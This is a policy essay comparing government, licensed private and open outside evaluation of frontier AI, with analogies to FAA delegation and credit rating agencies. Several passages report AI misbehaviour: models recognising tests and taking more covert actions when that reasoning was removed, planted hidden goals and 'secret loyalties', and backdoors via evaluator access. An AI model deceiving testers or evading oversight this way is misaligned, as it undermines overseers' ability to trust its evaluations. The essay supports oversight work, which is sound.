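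None of this shows that CAISI has marked Anthropic down. CAISI published its report on V4 Pro during the conflict, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 in it, well ahead of the Chinese model. A developer may still worry about handing its weights and internal documents to a government that is fighting it in court. If that government ran the only recognised tests, the developer could not get a recognised result elsewhere, and the public would struggle to tell whether a failing grade was honest or a punishment.

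### How testing returns to the company

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that would let the government block or reverse a deployment. The FAA is the only body that can certify an American airliner, but it has never had enough staff to do all the checking, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of it on the agency's behalf.

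Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. An international panel of aviation authorities found in *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate.

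The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its final report on the aircraft's design and certification, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents authorised to represent the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

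Staffing only partly explains the FAA's use of delegation, which Congress had encouraged for years. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending it would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary later defended the practice in principle.

A short-staffed regulator keeps the work that looks new or dangerous and delegates what looks routine, but it relies on the company's description to tell them apart. According to the House committee, Boeing staff chose in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. As officials do fewer tests themselves, they also get worse at spotting a misleading description.

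An AI evaluator could get into this position even with only five labs to cover. A government office with 20 testers, each working 46 weeks a year, could complete about 76 evaluations a year if each evaluation took four people three weeks. If each lab released one model version a month, there would be 60 a year, and the office could test them all. But if the law also covered models that companies use internally, as the SAFE AI Act would, and each lab produced three of those a month, the total would rise to 240, and the office could test less than a third of them. The developers would test the rest, and officials would read their reports.

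Khan concedes that the volume could grow in this way and thinks a mix of public and private assessors would then be reasonable. The original Great American AI Act draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Testing a model is fairly cheap compared with training one, so Khan expects the shortage to be in expert staff, whom the companies can pay far more. The government would have to hire people from the labs it tests, and many would probably go back, so Khan wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

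A deadline can make the effects of understaffing worse. Under the OpenAI proposal that Khan reviews, developers could release a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish its evaluation in time. Khan writes that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest." A limited extension would be safer, but a developer could then lose weeks of sales because a government office was short of staff.

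### How far the remedies go

Congress could address some of these weaknesses by giving the evaluator's director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for cause. That would make another one-week directorship less likely but not impossible. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission who had the same statutory protection. The SAFE AI Act would also give the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, whom a president can dismiss at will. And a well-protected director would be less answerable to voters, when that accountability was part of what made a public tester attractive.

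Fixed funding over several years, perhaps from a levy on all frontier developers, would stop a minister from punishing the evaluator for an unwelcome finding by cutting its next budget. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't specify an amount of funding. Secure funding would close the pay gap only if the evaluator were allowed to pay more than normal government salaries. Khan notes that the special hiring powers OpenAI suggests would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close that gap.

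Publishing methods helps outsiders detect both mistakes and political pressure. CAISI's report on V4 Pro lists its benchmarks, settings and token budgets, and a sceptic can download the model and repeat most of the tests. Outsiders cannot repeat tests on an unreleased American model. The government also cannot publish tests that rely on weapons secrets, which are the tests it is best placed to run. Khan would add independent validation and leave final authorship of the methods with the public body, since developers will inevitably help to write them.

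A second institute abroad does more, because it answers to a different government and can contradict the first in public. The UK AI Security Institute already does this to some extent, but its access to American models is voluntary, and the US government could presumably use an export-control order to keep a model from British testers. Both governments have also shifted their institutes towards national security, so a harm that neither regards as a security matter could easily go untested by either institute.

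## The case for a few licensed private evaluators

Supporters of licensing want the government to decide how safe AI models must be and private experts to check them. Private bodies could pay salaries that a government office can't, and they wouldn't work for the administration of the day. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worry that a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favour some person or group. The American agencies able to look for one all belong to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for loyalty to itself. The three would rather give the job to a team under Congress than to licensed firms, but their argument counts against any system in which the executive does all the testing.

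### From regulatory markets to a model law

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets an outcome and requires companies to buy regulation from a private regulator it has licensed. For example, the government might limit how often AI agents damage customers' computer systems. One private regulator might test each agent before release, while another might monitor agents in use. If the second prevents more damage for less money, it should win clients, and a regulator whose clients keep exceeding the limit should lose its licence.

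In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opted in. Those developers would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. When every developer must buy regulation, a strict body can lose clients only to other licensed bodies. In Ball's version developers could also leave the system and accept the legal risk, so a body would lose clients if meeting its standards were much more of a burden than the protection was worth.

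Fathom has turned the idea into a model law for IVOs, and Connecticut's pilot is similar but weaker. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that legislatures lack expertise and write rules too slowly for this technology, whereas IVOs would have to keep updating their methods. Certification would be voluntary, and a state could offer protection from lawsuits as an incentive.

All three versions assume that somebody can measure the outcome. Damage to computers is fairly easy to measure, but the risk that people lose control of an AI system is much harder. Cotra, who does this kind of work at METR, writes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and that developers' claims about it are mostly too vague to verify.

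If the government can't define the outcome precisely, the private body will define it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But under Fathom's plan, the IVOs write the technical criteria they test against, which makes them partly standard-setters.

Another assumption is that the bodies will compete by finding better methods. They could also compete by being lenient, because the developer chooses the body, pays it and wants to pass. A strict body might still attract clients if courts, insurers and customers could tell its certificates from those of lenient bodies. Theory can't settle which kind of competition would win, so the record of other industries with similar arrangements is better evidence.

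The threat of losing the licence is supposed to prevent leniency, but it works badly for rare disasters. Imagine one body that certifies five developers for ten years. If the body is strict, each developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and if it is lenient, the chance is 2%. Treating each developer's year as independent, the probabilities of a decade without any disaster are

strict: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

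lenient: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

A regulator that looked only at disasters would therefore leave the lenient body alone more than a third of the time and have grounds to punish the strict one almost two-fifths of the time. It would need other evidence, such as smaller incidents or repeated tests. Fathom's paper doesn't explain how an IVO would lose its authorisation.

### Why only a few

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier developers, and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let others take part if they disclose their holdings. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

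The small number of clients causes a similar problem. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could find clients outside frontier AI.

A short list of evaluators also makes it clearer who is responsible. If 30 researchers each test part of a system, nobody may be answerable for a part they all missed. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. They add that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings has improved results in financial auditing.

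Developers are also more willing to open their systems to a few bodies they trust. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives selected evaluators deep access and lets them share their conclusions. Each additional evaluator with deep access also gives attackers another target, and even trusted evaluators can have security problems. METR mentions in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

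Finally, three evaluators are easier to hold to a common standard than thirty. This is probably the weakest of the reasons, since a government could publish one standard for everybody, and Connecticut has shown that a short list doesn't guarantee a common standard.

These reasons are in tension with the theory of regulatory markets, which depends on competition between evaluators. Two or three bodies that hire from the same small group of experts may not compete hard, and a body that can't be replaced has little to fear from the regulator. Brundage and colleagues make much of the case for deep audits, but they want a large and diverse pool of auditors. They think it would encourage innovation and a variety of methods, and reduce the damage if one auditor failed.

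Some supporters of licensed or private auditing have a stake in it. Fathom exists partly to promote IVOs, although it says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Audit firms would sell the service, and developers would gain legal protection. The consultancy Accenture already works as an evaluator for Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has many authors, including Ball and staff of Fathom, METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and an AI insurance firm. Not all of them endorsed every claim, and people who know how to audit AI will usually have some connection to the business. But the prospect of a licence might make some supporters more enthusiastic about licensing.

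### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
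| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several model versions, written reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, safety documents, logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
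| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New ways of cheating; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

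The authors call the cost estimates highly uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

The higher levels need time because companies and their models keep changing. An audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead people about the company, because the developer has many other versions, including internal ones with wider permissions, and the auditor may have seen only the best-behaved product. A developer can also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the tests end. Components that each pass their own tests may still be dangerous in combination, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that takes many steps on its own. An auditor who stays for years can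 notice problems that one with three weeks and a public interface would mostly miss.

Depth of access also affects what evaluators can find. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team that could only query the model failed.

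These levels support long and deep access but not reliance on a single auditor. AAL-3 calls for multiple accredited auditors, with an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audits. AAL-4 adds separately selected teams with no shared dependencies. A law that named only one private evaluator, however good, would rule out the two highest levels.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

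METR already has something like the role that supporters of licensing imagine, though no law has given it a special position. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents inside those companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Its October review of Anthropic shows what a trusted outsider can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that, as of July, the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals that people did not intend. It based this conclusion on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Most of the others concern how well training has aligned the models and how well monitoring would limit the damage if they were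 misaligned.

METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which includes evidence that the public version leaves out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and that reason for reassurance will not last as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

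A member of the public who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the same conclusion about risk, but with too much confidence in the reasons for it. The review was fairly light, though. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document, so they could criticise the company's argument but produced no new test results, whereas even AAL-1 includes tests of the model.

The terms were also weak, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company's comments, but Anthropic might have used those powers on a harsher review.

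Anthropic has since improved the terms. On October 15 it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news article, that six evaluators had moved into the company and that it can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact what they publish.

The first results arrived in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version made this claim with less certainty, giving a central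 estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than disclosing nothing, but outsiders still have to trust that the missing evidence supports the conclusion, because they can't check it.

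### Shared staff, funders and assumptions

METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, but it does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. METR is also well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

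*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would disqualify METR from such work. METR's free model access is also worth a lot of money, even if METR never resells it.

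The funding links are harder to assess. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, according to Gyges, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR separated from, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where that money would end up but admits having no proof. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees wouldn't obviously cover a foundation whose donors are investors. Epoch AI, a research group that also studies frontier models, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 in its *Funders*. Two licensed evaluators could therefore look separate but depend on the same donor.

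METR's published work partly answers the concern about capture, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have written such critical reviews. Besides the unwelcome findings in October and November, METR had said in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

However, they don't show that METR would notice everything. METR was founded by people who worry about losing control of AI, and many at Anthropic share that worry. METR could judge Anthropic's evidence about loss of control very strictly and still pay little attention to, say, privacy or a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers. Licensing three evaluators with the same outlook would do little to fill such gaps. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is talking to Hugging Face,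 a company that hosts open AI models, which might broaden the range of outlooks a little.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A licence that included a legal right of access could solve the second problem. This is one of the better arguments for designating evaluators in law.

Cotra would address doubts about evaluators by publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer. Anthropic's redactions in November show how easily this can fail when the developer controls what is published. Brundage and colleagues would let an arbitrator or a standard-setting body decide disputes over redactions, and a licensing law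 could make this arrangement a condition of the licence.

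## The case for guaranteed access for many outside researchers

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Supporters of wide access want outsiders to be able to test AI models even if no developer or government has picked them. They want protection for anyone who tests a public AI product in good faith, and many also want qualified outsiders to have a right to see things the public can't.

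*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from facial recognition. NIST, which now houses CAISI, had tested this software regularly for years, but before 2019 it didn't measure whether error rates differed between demographic groups. By then, outside researchers had published Gender Shades, an audit that found such differences in commercial products. When NIST measured them in 2019, it found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST's testers had missed this because they hadn't looked for it, and nothing in the example suggests that they were incompetent or captured.

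Raji and colleagues would still require auditors to be accredited by a professional body, which would withdraw the credentials of anyone who sold a company's secrets. This is close to licensing, but public interest groups, law firms and journalists could apply as well as academics, and there would be no fixed number of places.

### How developers can stop an outside test

A researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, to test whether it refuses, looks to the company much like someone who wants a bomb. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms of use prohibited both the research and the misuse. The paper reports account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who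 was showing that it reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and couldn't easily open new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Companies can also threaten to sue, and in the United States they might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or the part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. Raji and colleagues list earlier cases involving other technologies. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

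According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks lead researchers to choose safer questions. Researchers may study text when images would be more revealing, or may share a serious finding only with friends. The evidence is informal, since it comes from conversations among people who do such research, and it leaves out anyone who gave up. Nobody knows how much testing these risks have prevented.

Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and that people without connections might never hear back. Some policies have improved since. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after reading a draft of their paper, and signatories of the EU's code of practice promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules.

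### How a safe harbour and a flaw report would work

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to penalise their accounts for it. The developer must not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

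Suppose a linguist named Bello suspects that Northmere's chatbot gives advice on poisons in Yoruba that it refuses to give in English. Bello applies to a university that vets researchers on Northmere's behalf and gets access through the university's key. Northmere can trace any misuse to the university, but it doesn't choose the researchers. Bello tests only the products that Northmere's disclosure policy covers and stays away from other users' data.

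The suspicion is correct. Bello promptly reports the flaw and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, before publishing. If Northmere's automated systems ban the account in the meantime, Bello can appeal, and Northmere must restore it if the research was in good faith. If Northmere sues anyway, the protection depends on Bello's conduct rather than identity. A criminal posing as a researcher would gain little, because the protection requires following the rules, including reporting the flaw.

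A company can't promise immunity from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose, so researchers who test for them would need the government to grant them legal protection. Longpre and colleagues also admit that giving researchers access through universities fails if developers pick only a few partners and leave out their critics.

Bello's flaw might also affect other developers' chatbots. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Bello would probably have to contact each developer separately. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and recipients didn't pass reports on to others by default. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no standard way to record its version or the product in which the flaw appeared. Developers need those details to fix the flaw.

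They built their own system after consulting 49 experts. It starts with a question about the type of flaw, then shows only the questions relevant to that type. It produces a machine-readable report that Bello can send in one step to several developers, a security coordination centre such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, and public incident databases. Bello can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

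This would save a lot of work, but it wouldn't require developers to reply or fix anything. Each additional recipient would also have instructions for an attack that still works. The reports may also not be representative. Raji and colleagues note that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, and something similar could happen with AI.

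### Permission from a company and a right in law

A safe harbour protects people who test what the public can already use. Outsiders need the company's help to test anything more, and social media research shows the risk of leaving that help voluntary.

Meta chose two academics for its studies of the 2020 US election, and they recruited the rest of the outside team. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't think it should be a model for others. The outsiders depended on Meta's staff to learn what data existed, so they could miss a question that the staff would have known to ask.

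Researchers later disputed one of the studies, which compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users of the newest-first feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, which made the usual feed look fairly good. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, during the experiment, which reduced untrustworthy news in the usual feed. The study may therefore have compared the newest-first feed with a version of the usual feed that had less untrustworthy news than normal. The original researchers stood by their results and noted that they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might produce different results.

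A developer may have a good reason to adjust a filter halfway through a test, but an AI evaluator who can't see the change could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a legal route to data. Under Article 40, they apply to a national regulator instead of the platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. Raji and colleagues criticised the Act for reserving this access for academics.

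The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The Act's simpler duty, to let researchers study data that is already public, has a longer and fairly discouraging record. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. By then the duty had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years. A right of access is much less useful if researchers have to wait years for enforcement, especially when AI developers replace their models every few months.

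### The security objection

Developers have serious reasons to refuse. If somebody leaks a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model and train away its safeguards. A report on how a model helps with a biological weapon may itself help somebody build one. Competitors would pay a lot to know how a developer trains its models. And even if nearly every outsider is careful, numbers matter. If each tester independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious leak, the chance that at least one of N testers does so is

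1 − 0.999ᴺ,

which is about 1% for ten testers and 63% for a thousand.

Security breaches in remote testing can happen without malice. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts the threats by how capable and determined an attacker would have to be. They range from a government stealing the weights through a software flaw that nobody else knows about to an evaluator accidentally posting an access key publicly.

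The most detailed assessment of the risks of outside access comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), produced with support from Google, drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft, tampering and accidental exposure.

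Permission to change a model's internals was rated the riskiest kind of access. A malicious evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's login, could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Read-only access to the internals still rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Querying the model was among the safest kinds of access overall, though it rated high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, since someone can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. But developers already sell query access to the public, so outside testers of the public version add little to that risk.

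The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their clearest example of a leak after release to researchers dates from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to people it had approved. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against giving outsiders a copy of the weights, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose the outsiders, because Meta had chosen who received LLaMA.

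A short list of evaluators has security problems of its own. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. With only two or three licensed firms, nearly every evaluator would work for several developers.

Wide access also costs money. Developers would need staff to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, and the people who know how to do this are often busy. Long tests can delay a release, or the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that the released version differs from the tested one. Charnock and colleagues think that common standards and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden, but supervising a thousand testers would still be expensive.

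The developers' position is more restrictive. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a system in which developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Outsiders would get only the minimum information necessary, and only after showing that they can keep it safe. Asking for proof of security is reasonable, but letting the developer judge that proof is harder to defend, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's last report could find the evaluator's security inadequate.

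### Many testers at low depth, few at high depth

Much of the security objection applies to deep access, while the case for admitting many researchers is largely about public products, so a graded system could give both sides a good part of what they want. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched them to the code of practice's terms for appropriate access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

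| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The system prompt, a list of safeguards, general facts about training data | Minor updates; models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train it further on their own data and see some internal activations and output probabilities | Test methods, performance of safety filters, share of training data with dangerous uses | Large jumps in capability |
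| AL3, white-box | Inspect and alter all internal states | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of training data | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the result |

The levels describe the depth of access but not how many people should have each. A graded system would add those numbers. Anybody who followed the safe harbour's rules could test public models at AL1. Perhaps a few dozen accredited groups could work at AL2 through an interface on the developer's servers, which would log their activity without releasing the weights. A handful could have AL3 in a secure facility. AL2 still carries some risk, because a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities.

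Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site testing the safest format but thought it unfeasible in March 2025, mainly because governments would fear espionage by foreign inspectors and no international body existed to reassure them. METR's evaluators have since worked on site at Anthropic, so on-site testing is feasible at least when both sides agree. For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell thought sealed computing environments most promising, but they didn't know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. Simpler measures would prevent many careless leaks. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys and systems that block evaluators from exporting data.

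Somebody still has to decide which researchers move up to a deeper level of access. If developers decide, researchers again need permission from the companies they study. A regulator or an accrediting body could decide instead, and developers could object on security grounds, as platforms can under the Digital Services Act.

Black-box testing may also be getting weaker. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume every black-box result is affected by models recognising tests, as GPT-5.5 did. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from OpenAI's o3, which required more than black-box access, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations and versions with fewer safeguards, and says outsiders should normally get the same kinds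 of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo Research would benefit from this access because it evaluates models for a living, but that doesn't invalidate the experiment.

The argument that outside evaluators need deep access can support either a few licensed evaluators or wide access. If only deep access can reveal whether a model is deceiving its testers, a thousand people with ordinary accounts may add little on that question, and no developer could safely give all of them its model's internals. But the same argument implies that a developer can't meet its obligations by pointing outsiders to the public version. If outsiders should have the same access as internal testers, that is a reason to make access a legal right, since developers have rarely offered so much voluntarily.

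Apollo Research, however, is mostly concerned with loss of control. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Yoruba, nothing is concealed, and any Yoruba speaker with an ordinary account can find the problem. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different people try to break the system. It would be better if some of those people had a safe way to report what they found.

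### What evidence on leaks would settle

The dispute over how many people should have deep access depends largely on how often evaluators leak, and nobody has published that rate. To calculate it, developers would have to report not only incidents but also how many outside evaluations took place at each level of access, how many people took part and for how long, and what safeguards they used. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect such data and use it to correct their ratings.

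Leaks by outside researchers would be most usefully compared with leaks by the developers' own employees and contractors. In 2025, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with economic espionage over the theft of information about the company's AI supercomputers. If accredited outsiders leaked no more often than staff with similar access, security would be a poor reason to keep them out, though adding people would still add some risk. If they leaked several times as often despite good safeguards, or if leaks rose steeply with the number of groups, the case for a short list would be much stronger.

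It will take many evaluations without a leak to show that leaks are rare. After n such evaluations, we can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean evaluations at AL3 would still be compatible with a leak in one of every ten, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Developers and regulators could learn faster from near misses, such as stolen logins that the safeguards made useless, and from hiring attackers to try to steal a model through an evaluator's account. This evidence matters much less for AL1 access to public models, because a tester with that access can leak little that a paying customer couldn't.

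## What credit ratings show about legally privileged evaluators

AI evaluation is too new to show whether a privileged legal position lowers an evaluator's standards. Credit rating agencies have held such a position in the United States since 1975, and economists have measured some of its effects. An agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's scale runs from Aaa, the safest, down to C. Bonds rated Baa or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or junk. The borrower usually pays for the rating, much as a developer usually pays a private AI evaluator.

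### How three agencies became official

American regulators used ratings long before 1975. In 1936 the Treasury Department told banks not to buy bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. At that time investors paid for ratings by buying the manuals. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) explains that Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, possibly because photocopiers had made the manuals easy to share.

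In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American securities markets, added credit ratings to a rule on brokers' capital. A broker had to count its bonds at a discount in case they lost value, and the size of the discount now depended on their ratings. The SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", because otherwise a firm could set up its own agency and give its investments high ratings. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that the three dominant agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, already had national standing. Bank and insurance regulators then adopted the same list.

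The SEC didn't say what an agency had to do to get on its list of recognised rating agencies. Kisgen and Strahan (2009) report in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* that the main test was whether an agency was already nationally recognised, a status a newcomer could hardly gain while its ratings had no legal use. The SEC admitted only four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, and by 2000 mergers had reduced the list to the original three. The SEC added DBRS, a Toronto agency, in 2003 and A.M. Best, an insurance specialist, in 2005.

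A 2006 law required the SEC to set clearer criteria for recognising rating agencies, and by January 2009 there were ten recognised agencies. By then the agencies had badly overrated securities backed by subprime mortgages. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate Banking Committee that regulators had given the force of law to the judgements of a few firms, and he advised withdrawing it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly did so by requiring federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules. It also required the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year. But state insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

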